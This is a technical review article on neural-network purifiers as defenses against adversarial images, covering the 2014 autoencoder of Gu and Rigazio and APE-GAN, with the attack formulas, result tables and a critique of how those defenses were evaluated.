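# Trained denoising networks as defenses against adversarial images: APE-GAN, the guided denoiser and Defense-VAE

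## Adversarial examples, purifiers and what an attacker knows

A purifier is a neural network that cleans an image before it reaches an image classifier. It is meant to undo adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. To build one family of purifiers, researchers attack a large set of clean images, then train a network to turn each attacked image back into its original. The idea dates from 2014. Its best-known versions, APE-GAN, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and Defense-VAE, appeared in 2017 and 2018 with high reported accuracy. Other researchers soon broke APE-GAN and HGD by computing attacks through the purifier and the classifier together.

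### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes one score per class, and assigns the label with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could take a correctly classified image, alter it so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and get a wrong label. They called such images adversarial examples and managed to make one for every image they tried.

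Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an average adversarial distortion of about 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify only 5% of the digits.

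In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the sum shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images, even though no input moves by more than ε. Under random noise, the effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

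### How small is small

Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, with every value between 0 and 1. Two distances matter for what follows:

L∞ distance: the largest single change, maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 distance: the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Under the L∞ distance, an attacker may change every pixel by up to a perturbation budget ε. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers tend to give ε as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can change a mid-grey value of 128 to anything from 124 to 132, a shift of up to about 1.6% of the full range.

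The same change can be small by one of the two distances and large by the other. Inception v3, a widely used classifier for the ImageNet dataset of photographs, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three color channels, or 268,203 numbers. Shifting each number by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 8.1. Changing 66 of them from 0 to 1 gives the same L2 distance, but the L∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

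Budgets don't compare well across datasets either. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept to 16/255 or less on ImageNet because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. Experiments on MNIST often allow 0.3, nearly five times as much, because MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white and a person can still read the digit after a large shift.

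### Four attacks

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss J(x, y), which is high when the classifier gives the true class y of an image x a low probability. In most attacks, the attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓJ to decide how to change each pixel value, because it measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases.

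The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It is crude and takes little compute, but it often works. With a budget of ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of roughly 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, so a larger budget helps a one-step attacker very little.

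More steps help more than a bigger step. Iterative FGSM, from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the move with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) )

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255 and set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16/255.

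Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, looks almost the same:

x₀ = a random point within ε of x,  xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) )

Like Clip, the projection Π returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the difference is the random start, and they call the attack's name somewhat confusing for that reason. The random start lets the attacker try again from elsewhere if one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than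 PGD. Their evidence is experimental, and they did not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

FGSM and its descendants fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner, fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The attacker picks a wrong class t and solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1,

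where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′) denotes the logits, the raw class scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second, a margin loss, measures how far the logit of the target class t is below the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, this loss is zero once t's logit reaches that level, and then only the distance matters. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger change to the image. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker uses binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

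Researchers therefore report results differently for these attacks. For FGSM or PGD, they usually give the accuracy that remains at a stated ε. The success rate of C&W is often 100% with or without a defense, so the informative number is how much more the attacker had to change the image when the defense was in place.

### Transfer between models

All four attacks need the gradients of some model, but not necessarily the model under attack. An adversarial image made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, even between networks trained on separate images. Images made against an MNIST network with two layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, but images made against the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time.

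In their 2018 survey of attacks, Kurakin and colleagues put transfer rates between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. An attacker can improve the odds by building an image that fools several models at once, on the theory that it will then fool another. An attacker can also send the target many queries and train a substitute on its outputs, so that the substitute comes to share the target's weak points. Raising κ in the C&W attack also helps. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites work linking transfer to perturbations that align with the models' weights, which fits the linear account above.

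### The purifier and the end-to-end model

The target classifier f is pretrained. A purifier G (or denoiser, used here as a synonym) takes an image and returns one of the same size, which f then classifies. The two form a single network, the end-to-end model f∘G, which takes an input image x and returns the class scores f(G(x)).

Ideally, G would map the attacked image x + δ back to x and leave a clean x unchanged. In practice, it leaves some of the perturbation and removes some of the image's detail, but the defense succeeds if f still gives the output the right label.

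Since G is itself a neural network, gradients pass through it as they pass through f. The loss of the end-to-end model on input x is J(G(x), y), and by the chain rule its gradient is

∇ₓ J(G(x), y) = (∂G/∂x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤJ(u, y), taken at u = G(x)

The rightmost factor is how the loss changes with the cleaned image u, and the factor to its left is how u changes with the submitted image. Standard software handles both in one backward pass, so every attack in this section applies to f∘G unchanged. For C&W, the attacker replaces Z(x′) with Z(G(x′)), as Carlini and Wagner did in *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks” are Not Robust* (2017). An attacker who ignores the purifier uses ∇ₓJ(x, y) instead, which leaves out the factor for G and evaluates the loss gradient at the submitted image rather than the cleaned one.

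The design was attractive largely for practical reasons. Its main rival, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images, which is slow and means replacing a model that may already be in use. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, list among their method's advantages that the original classifier needs no retraining. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, claim that their purifier can also be trained without knowing the target's architecture or weights, can serve several classifiers, and works alongside adversarial training. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that a denoiser trained with one ImageNet classifier protected a second classifier almost as well as a denoiser trained for the second.

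This independence is limited because the attacked training images must be made using some classifier's gradients, and Liao and colleagues also use the target classifier to compute the denoiser's training loss.

Some purifiers, including MagNet, Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, learn only from clean images rather than from pairs of attacked and clean images. They then move a suspect image toward what they have learned clean images look like. Meng and Chen (2017) chose this approach in *MagNet* because a defense trained on adversarial examples is specific to the process that generated them. Purifiers trained on pairs face this problem.

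### What the attacker knows

An accuracy figure for a purifier means little without a description of the attacker. Four cases come up repeatedly.

| Attack | Weights of the classifier f | Presence of a purifier | Weights of the purifier G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Known | Not known | Not known |
| Grey-box | Known | Known | Not known |
| Black-box | Not known | Sometimes known | Not known |
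| White-box | Known | Known | Known |

The oblivious attacker computes an image that fools f alone, without taking G into account. The image still passes through G, so the attack's success depends on transfer from f to f∘G. The term "oblivious" comes from work on detectors, networks that try to flag adversarial images rather than clean them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a paper on detectors also by Carlini and Wagner, calls this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary.

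A grey-box attacker, who knows that a purifier is in use, can do better by training a private copy G′, attacking f∘G′ with full gradients, and relying on the attack to transfer to the real pipeline. This transfer is much easier because both pipelines include a purifier.

Black-box attackers don't have the weights of the classifier or the purifier. They work from their own models or, if they can query the system, from its responses. Some know that the system uses a purifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018) note in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that only the exact parameters of the defense are secret in the black-box setting.

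White-box attackers have full access to the purifier G and the classifier f, so they can differentiate through f∘G directly. They can produce any image that an attacker with less knowledge could, so a defense cannot do better against the best white-box attack than against the best oblivious one at the same budget. More generally, accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, single out the common practice of making adversarial images on the original classifier and testing them on the defended one. If the two models have different enough weaknesses, the defended model will look robust even if it is not.

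Researchers use these terms loosely. Shen and colleagues define a white-box adversary as one with complete access to the target model, by which they mean the classifier without APE-GAN. Li and Ji also generate their "white-box" images on the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues do the same with HGD, though they acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right term under Carlini and Wagner's definition. In all three cases, "white-box" accuracy means accuracy against an oblivious attack. In 2018, researchers began openly disputing whether this is the right kind of attack to test a defense against.

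Papers also use "black-box" differently. The "blackbox" attacker in MagNet knows the classifier's weights and lacks only the defense's, while Uesato and colleagues treat "black-box" and "oblivious" as synonyms. Despite the footnote, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still uses the original labels, describing HGD as making the target model more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks.

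## The first autoencoder trained to undo attacks (2014)

A year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, Gu and Rigazio (2014), two researchers at a Panasonic laboratory in Silicon Valley, trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from images. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they worked only with MNIST digits and small classifiers, but they ran both of the tests that matter for a purifier. The network cleaned images very well when the attack had targeted only the classifier. They then attacked the purifier and classifier together, which took smaller changes to the image than attacking the classifier alone.

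### Cleaning attacked digits

The experiments used four classifiers, with error rates between 0.9% and 2.0% on clean test digits. Two were fully connected networks with two hidden layers each, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The third classified digits from 400 features learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The fourth was a convolutional network.

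For the attack, Gu and Rigazio borrowed the method of Szegedy and colleagues, usually called L-BFGS after the optimization routine it relies on. Like the later C&W attack, it looks for a small change r that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class t:

minimize c · ‖r‖₂ + J(x + r, t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues searched for a constant c for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio set one c per classifier, picking the value that gave the least distortion while still fooling the classifier at least about 99% of the time. They report distortion as an average change per pixel. Their printed formula lacks the square root that Szegedy and colleagues used, but the values are of similar size, so they are almost certainly root-mean-square changes too. If so, multiplying them by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, gives the L2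 distance. The bare classifiers failed at distortions of 0.084 to 0.098, or L2 distances of about 2.4 to 2.7.

Gu and Rigazio first tried to disrupt the attack with simple methods. Light blurring cut the 100-unit network's error on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error on clean ones from 1.8% to 2.6%. Heavier blurring helped the convolutional network more, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Adding random noise also led to correct classifications for some attacked images, though neither method came close to restoring normal accuracy. Gu and Rigazio had expected adversarial examples to lie in tiny pockets, so that a small random change would move them out, but concluded that the pockets were fairly large.

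Their autoencoder did far better. It had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, so it had to compress every digit to 128 numbers. They trained it to map attacked digits to the clean originals, and to map clean digits to themselves so that it would leave unattacked images alone. The training images came from MNIST's training set, and the attacked images for testing came from its test set.

For each of the four classifiers, they trained an autoencoder on attacks against it, then tested that autoencoder on attacks against all four. Each row below gives one classifier's error rate on images attacked to fool it, after an autoencoder had cleaned them. Without cleaning, every error rate would be close to 100%.

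| Classifier under attack | Autoencoder trained on attacks against the 100-unit network | … the 200-unit network | … the autoencoder-feature network | … the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| 200-unit network | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Autoencoder-feature network | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Convolutional network | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 2.6% |

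On clean digits, each classifier with its own autoencoder in front had an error rate between 1.1% and 2.1%, at most a few tenths of a percentage point higher than without it.

Gu and Rigazio concluded from the table that the autoencoders generalize very well, and among the three networks without convolutions they do. When an autoencoder was trained on attacks against one of those networks and tested on attacks against the convolutional one, or the reverse, error was two to four times as high as for an autoencoder trained on attacks against the tested network. That is still a large recovery, but only the classifier had changed, not the attack algorithm. The test was also fairly easy, because an attack tuned for minimal distortion probably leaves many images just across the classifier's boundary, where a purifier can correct the classification by removing only part of the perturbation.

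Gu and Rigazio also trained a denoising autoencoder without any attacked images. They added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of a digit and trained the network to recover the original. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, error on attacked digits fell to 5.0% and 4.9% for the two fully connected networks, 11.5% for the autoencoder-feature network and 9.1% for the convolutional one. These errors are nearly as low as those from an autoencoder trained on attacks against a different kind of classifier from the one it defends. Training with stronger noise, at σ = 0.5, gave errors of 10.0% to 16.3%.

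### Attacks on the stacked network

Every result so far comes from what is now called an oblivious attack. Gu and Rigazio then joined each classifier to its autoencoder and ran the same attack on the combined network.

| Classifier | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, autoencoder in front | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 0.084 | 0.049 | −42% |
| 200-unit network | 0.087 | 0.051 | −41% |
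| Autoencoder-feature network | 0.098 | 0.043 | −56% |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | −60% |

Unsurprisingly, the attack worked, since gradients pass through the autoencoder too, but Gu and Rigazio were surprised that the purifier had made the attack easier. They report the same weakness for the autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, without giving distortion figures, and suggest that imperfect training caused it in that case.

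Their tentative explanation was that the autoencoder trained on attacks could have more blind spots on the classification task than a network trained for it end to end, because the autoencoder was trained without reference to that task.

These are averages on one small dataset, and a purifier does not always have this effect. Researchers saw it again on ImageNet in 2018, with the guided denoiser. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, whose autoencoders learn from clean images, the average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Part of that increase may reflect a harder task. They did not use MagNet's weights, so they had to build images that fooled many autoencoders of their own and would transfer to MagNet. The images also had to get past MagNet's detectors.

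### Why a purifier can make a classifier easier to attack

The chain rule shows how both outcomes are possible. Like the attacker's gradient, the pipeline's sensitivity is the product of a factor for the classifier and a factor for the purifier. The purifier's factor is its Jacobian J_G, a table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel, so a small perturbation δ reaches the classifier as roughly J_G·δ. Szegedy and colleagues had already applied this reasoning to the layers of a single network, showing that the network's sensitivity is at most the product of its layers' sensitivities. A purifier adds more layers. The pipeline gets safer if the purifier shrinks every perturbation that the classifier is sensitive to, but if it enlarges even one of them, the attacker may gain a better direction than any the classifier had before.

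Training on pairs controls J_G in only some directions. The purifier learns from the attacked images to shrink the perturbations they contain, and from the clean images to preserve the differences between digits. Its behavior in directions that don't appear in the training images has no effect on the training loss.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Let an image be three numbers (a, b, c), which can be negative for simplicity. Clean images have b = c = 0, with a = 1 for one class and a = −1 for the other. The classifier f picks the class by the sign of the score a + 4b.

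For the clean image (1, 0, 0), FGSM lowers a and b by ε each and leaves c unchanged, because the score does not depend on c. The attacked image is (1 − ε, −ε, 0) and its score is 1 − 5ε, so f misclassifies it once ε exceeds 0.2. For the other class, the signs are reversed.

Now consider the purifier

G(a, b, c) = (a − b, 2c, c)

It maps (1 − ε, −ε, 0) back to exactly (1, 0, 0) for any ε. It does the same for the other class and leaves clean images unchanged, so its training loss is zero. It also defeats every FGSM attack computed on f, at any budget. By the tests in the first table, it would be a perfect defense.

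But the pipeline f∘G computes (a − b) + 4 · 2c, which is a − b + 8c. An attacker who knows this lowers a, raises b and lowers c, each by ε. The score becomes 1 − 10ε, so the pipeline fails once ε exceeds 0.1, half the budget needed against f alone. The smallest successful attack in L2 distance also shrinks by about half, from 1/√17 ≈ 0.24 to 1/√66 ≈ 0.12. The pipeline is easier to attack because the purifier copies c, which was harmless before, into the coordinate where the classifier is most sensitive, and doubles it.

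The factor 2 is arbitrary. Replacing it with any other number k gives a purifier with the same training loss and the same results against oblivious attacks, but the pipeline then fails at ε = 1/(2 + 4|k|). With k = 0 that is 0.5, a real improvement over the bare classifier. Once |k| exceeds 0.75, the pipeline fails at a smaller ε than the bare classifier does.

The initial weights might determine k if the data do not. In gradient descent, the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Since c is zero in every training image, the weight on c keeps its random initial value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general result of this kind for two-layer classifiers whose training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. The first-layer weights keep their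 initial values in all directions perpendicular to the data, so with high probability the gradient in those directions is at least √(kℓ/2md). Here d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of them perpendicular to the data, m the number of hidden units, and k (unrelated to the factor above) the number of hidden units active on the image in question. Starting from smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, reduces this gradient.

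Real digits only roughly fit that assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, so most of the 784 are nearly unused. Attacked training images add some directions, but only the ones the attack used. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) similarly predicted that training classifiers on noisy or attacked images should remove a certain class of adversarial examples but leave room for others.

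Random noise reaches every direction, so in the three-number example, noise in c would push k to zero. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) had shown that training an autoencoder to remove a little Gaussian noise is much like penalizing the Jacobian of its whole reconstruction, and later researchers used Gaussian noise to build denoisers with certified guarantees. Yet the noise-trained autoencoder of 2014 was also easier to attack once stacked. One likely reason is that the penalty adds up the purifier's sensitivity over all 784 directions, so a few bad ones contribute little to the total, and an attacker needs only one. Noise did little for classifiers either. Two MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with it still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, about as many as an ordinary network.

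More recent measurements support the idea that a purifier's sensitivity determines its robustness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) studied purifiers built from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove random noise in many steps. They froze the model's internal randomness so that the attacker faced a fixed function, then divided the size of a small random perturbation after purification by its size before. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, one type of purifier was 0.1% accurate under attack when this ratio was 0.55, and 23.7% accurate when it was 0.23. Other types of purifier fell on the same curve. Purification also moved the attacked images further from the clean originals, raising the average L2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6 in one case. Gu and Rigazio trained their networks to bring images close to the clean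 originals, but this is evidently not necessary for robustness, and their stacked networks show that it isn't sufficient.

*Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020), by contrast, reports that a simple autoencoder improved accuracy under both white-box and black-box attack, and describes autoencoders as having some inherent robustness. This is consistent with the chain rule, because a purifier may happen to shrink perturbations in the directions that affect the classifier, although training on pairs of attacked and clean images doesn't guarantee it.

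### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio responded by giving up on a separate purifier. In their view adversarial examples are unavoidable in any feed-forward network, so the realistic goal is to make the smallest successful attack larger and easier to notice. They proposed to train the classifier itself to respond less to small changes, and called the result a Deep Contractive Network. The name comes from the contractive autoencoder, whose training penalizes the sensitivity of its compressed features to the input. Ideally they would have minimized

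J(x, t) + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖

where t is now the correct label, y is the network's output, and λ sets how much its sensitivity to the input counts. This was expensive to compute at the time, so they penalized each layer separately:

J(x, t) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and h₀ is the image. Keeping every factor in the chain small keeps the product small. However, the shortcut also needlessly penalizes a layer for sensitivity that later layers would have cancelled. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that it limits what the network can learn and does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem.

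The penalty increased the distortion needed to fool each of the four classifiers. Distortion rose from 0.084 to 0.107 for the 100-unit network, from 0.087 to 0.102 for the 200-unit network, from 0.098 to 0.106 for the autoencoder-feature network, and from 0.095 to 0.106 for the convolutional one. These gains, between 8% and 27%, are modest, and the attack still succeeded every time. Clean error rose by up to half a percentage point. Simply adding Gaussian noise to every layer of the 200-unit network during training gave much of the same benefit, with a distortion of 0.099 compared with 0.102 for the penalty. Combining the penalty with noise at the input gave 0.108.

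The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that this robustness was shown against L-BFGS attacks and that many stronger attacks have appeared since. The penalty Gu and Rigazio had wanted to use was more successful later. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) introduced an efficient way to train with penalties on the gradient through the whole network. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba applied a gradient penalty to a modern ImageNet classifier, penalizing the gradient of the loss on clean images only. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the classifier kept 51.6% accuracy under a strong suite of white-box and black-box attacks, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and training took about 60% as much computation.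 They found that the method depends on smooth activation functions and fails with ReLU, the piecewise linear function that Gu and Rigazio used in their fully connected networks.

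## APE-GAN and the attack that broke it (2017)

Gu and Rigazio gave up on separate purifiers after their 2014 experiments. In July 2017, Shen and colleagues at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing proposed APE-GAN, a convolutional purifier that they tested on color photographs as well as handwritten digits. They called it a new perspective on defense and did not cite the 2014 paper. They also did not repeat that paper's most revealing experiment, which attacked the purifier and classifier together. Carlini and Wagner ran that attack on APE-GAN in November 2017, and it succeeded every time.

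### A generator that receives an image

The name stands for adversarial perturbation elimination with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. An ordinary GAN consists of two networks that train together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training images rather than from the generator. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one objective, where E denotes an average:

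min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. In theory, the process settles when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

Shen and colleagues kept both networks but fed the generator an attacked image x′ instead of random numbers. The discriminator learns to tell the clean originals, which serve as the real images, from the reconstructions G(x′). After training, only the generator goes in front of the classifier. Shen's team argued that a GAN and a purifier have the same goal, because reconstructions that follow the distribution of clean images contain no adversarial perturbation.

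That argument leaves a gap. The discriminator examines one image at a time and has no access to the label or the original. If the generator turned an attacked 7 into a flawless 1, the discriminator would have no grounds for rating it as fake, but the classifier would still get the label wrong. Something else has to tie each reconstruction to its own original, and in APE-GAN that is the second part of the generator's loss:

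L_G = 0.7 · L_pixel + 0.3 · L_adv

L_pixel = (1/WH) · Σ (x − G(x′))², summed over the W × H pixels

L_adv = Σ [1 − log D(G(x′))], summed over the training images

The combination of squared pixel error and an adversarial term comes from work on super-resolution, where a network adds detail to a small image. Squared pixel error alone tends to produce blur, because when several originals are plausible, their average has the lowest expected error. The adversarial term penalizes blur if the blur helps the discriminator recognize reconstructions. The 1 in that term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training.

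The weights of 0.7 on pixel error and 0.3 on the adversarial term don't show which has more influence on training, because the two terms are on different scales. If a generator returns a CIFAR-10 image attacked at ε = 0.1 unchanged, the pixel error is at most 0.1² = 0.01, or 0.007 after weighting. If the discriminator gives the same image a probability of 0.5, the adversarial term without its constant is about 0.69, or 0.21 after weighting. The larger term doesn't necessarily have more influence, because training depends on how fast each term changes rather than on its size.

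### The discriminator loss as printed

The standard loss for a discriminator that separates clean images from reconstructions is

−Σ [ log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(x′))) ]

Shen and colleagues instead print

−Σ [ log D(x) + log D(G(x′)) ]

Without the "1 −", the discriminator can minimize the printed loss by giving every image, clean or reconstructed, a probability of 1. It would then no longer tell them apart, and the generator would learn almost nothing from it, because the gradient through the discriminator vanishes as that probability approaches 1. APE-GAN would in effect be a denoising autoencoder trained on pixel error.

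Their overall objective has a different problem, which is that it has no upper limit. The discriminator maximizes E[log D(x)] − E[log D(G(x′))], again without the "1 −" but with a minus sign between the terms. This rewards the discriminator for giving reconstructions a low probability, but −log D grows indefinitely as D approaches 0, whereas the standard objective can never exceed zero. The two printed formulas also contradict each other, because their second terms have opposite signs.

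Both are probably misprints. The paper gives the standard GAN formula correctly a few pages earlier, and its text describes a discriminator that learns to tell clean images from reconstructed ones. Still, it reports no results for a generator trained on pixel error alone, so its experiments don't show how much the discriminator contributes to the defense.

### Layers and training

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generator has four layers. The first two are convolutions with 64 and 128 filters of size 3 × 3. The filters move across the image in steps of two (a stride of 2), so each layer halves the height and width. Two deconvolutions, also with a stride of 2, then restore the original size, and a sigmoid keeps every output value between 0 and 1. The ImageNet generator has three convolutions and three deconvolutions. The discriminators also use convolutions with a stride of 2, three for the small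 datasets and four for ImageNet, followed by fully connected layers that produce a single probability.

APE-GAN's generator reduces the image's height and width but doesn't compress it. A 28 × 28 MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, becomes a 7 × 7 grid with 128 numbers at each position, or 6,272 in all. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had to pass the same digit through only 128 numbers. APE-GAN can therefore pass a perturbation through to its output, and it removes one only to the extent that it has learned to in training.

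Shen and colleagues trained one purifier per dataset:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM budget ε in training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8/255 |
| Training images | Full training set | Full training set | 50,000, chosen at random |
| Passes through the images | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Images per batch | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| Input size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, color | 256 × 256, color |

Every input was an FGSM image at the single strength shown. Shen and colleagues don't mention clean images in their training procedure, though Gu and Rigazio had included them in theirs. The discriminator often learned faster than the generator, so Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice in each iteration, which kept the discriminator's loss from falling to zero.

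The APE-GAN paper doesn't specify which classifier's gradients were used to make the training images. If it was the same classifier that was later attacked with FGSM, those tests were especially favorable to the defense.

### Results against seven attacks

The tests used FGSM, the L-BFGS attack from the 2014 experiments, and five others. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, steps toward the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) scores how strongly each pixel affects the classification, then changes the most influential pixels one at a time until the classifier outputs the target label. The last three are versions of the C&W attack. C&W-L2 minimizes the Euclidean length of the change, C&W-L∞ the largest change to any pixel, and C&W-L0 the number of pixels changed.

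Each cell below gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabeled, first without APE-GAN and then with it. For ImageNet, an image counts as mislabeled if the highest-scoring of the 1,000 labels is wrong.

| Input | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 22.9 → 24.0 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 0.8 → 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.2 → 24.5 | 11.3 → 10.7 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| FGSM | 72.9 → 40.1 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 96.3 → 2.8 |
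| L-BFGS | 93.3 → 42.9 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.4 → 2.2 |
| DeepFool | 98.4 → 45.9 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 97.1 → 2.2 |
| C&W-L2 | 99.7 → 26.1 | 100.0 → 30.5 | 100.0 → 1.5 |
| C&W-L∞ | 100.0 → 27.0 | 100.0 → 32.2 | 100.0 → 1.2 |
| C&W-L0 | 100.0 → 29.4 | 100.0 → 46.9 | 100.0 → 27.0 |
| JSMA | 98.7 → 45.0 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 97.8 → 38.6 |

APE-GAN raised the error on clean images by only 0.4 percentage points on the small datasets and 1.1 on ImageNet. It also helped slightly with random noise, which was not in its training data.

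The rows are not fully comparable, because the classifier changes along with the attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, Shen and colleagues ran the C&W attacks on a network from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work that mislabels 20.2% of clean images, but ran L-BFGS and DeepFool on a ResNet that mislabels only 7.1%. C&W-L2 therefore has a higher error than L-BFGS after purification (30.5% against 19.9%), even though it is only about 10 points above its classifier's error on clean images and L-BFGS is about 13 points above. The same design weakens their claim that APE-GAN works with any classifier. Each purifier protected two or three classifiers, but they tested most of the attacks on only one classifier per dataset.

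### Weak spots in the reported results

A purifier trained only on FGSM images did better on MNIST against C&W-L2, a much stronger attack, than against FGSM. On ImageNet the difference was 14 points. One reason is that C&W-L2 with κ = 0, like the L-BFGS attack of 2014, tends to leave images just across the classifier's boundary, where almost any disturbance can move them back. FGSM changes every image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would have been enough to alter the classification. Shen and colleagues encountered the fragility of images near the boundary when storing their attacked images, which they had to save as floating-point numbers because rounding each value to one of the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them.

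A result mentioned in passing in their appendix supports the same point. They took the CIFAR-10 images they had made with L-BFGS, DeepFool and C&W to attack the other two networks and gave them to a third classifier, a DenseNet. It mislabeled 10.7%, 12.5% and 11.8% of them, respectively, compared with 9.9% of clean images. Changing the classifier, without using a purifier, undid these attacks almost completely. APE-GAN's low error rates on the same kinds of images are therefore weak evidence that it removes adversarial perturbations in general.

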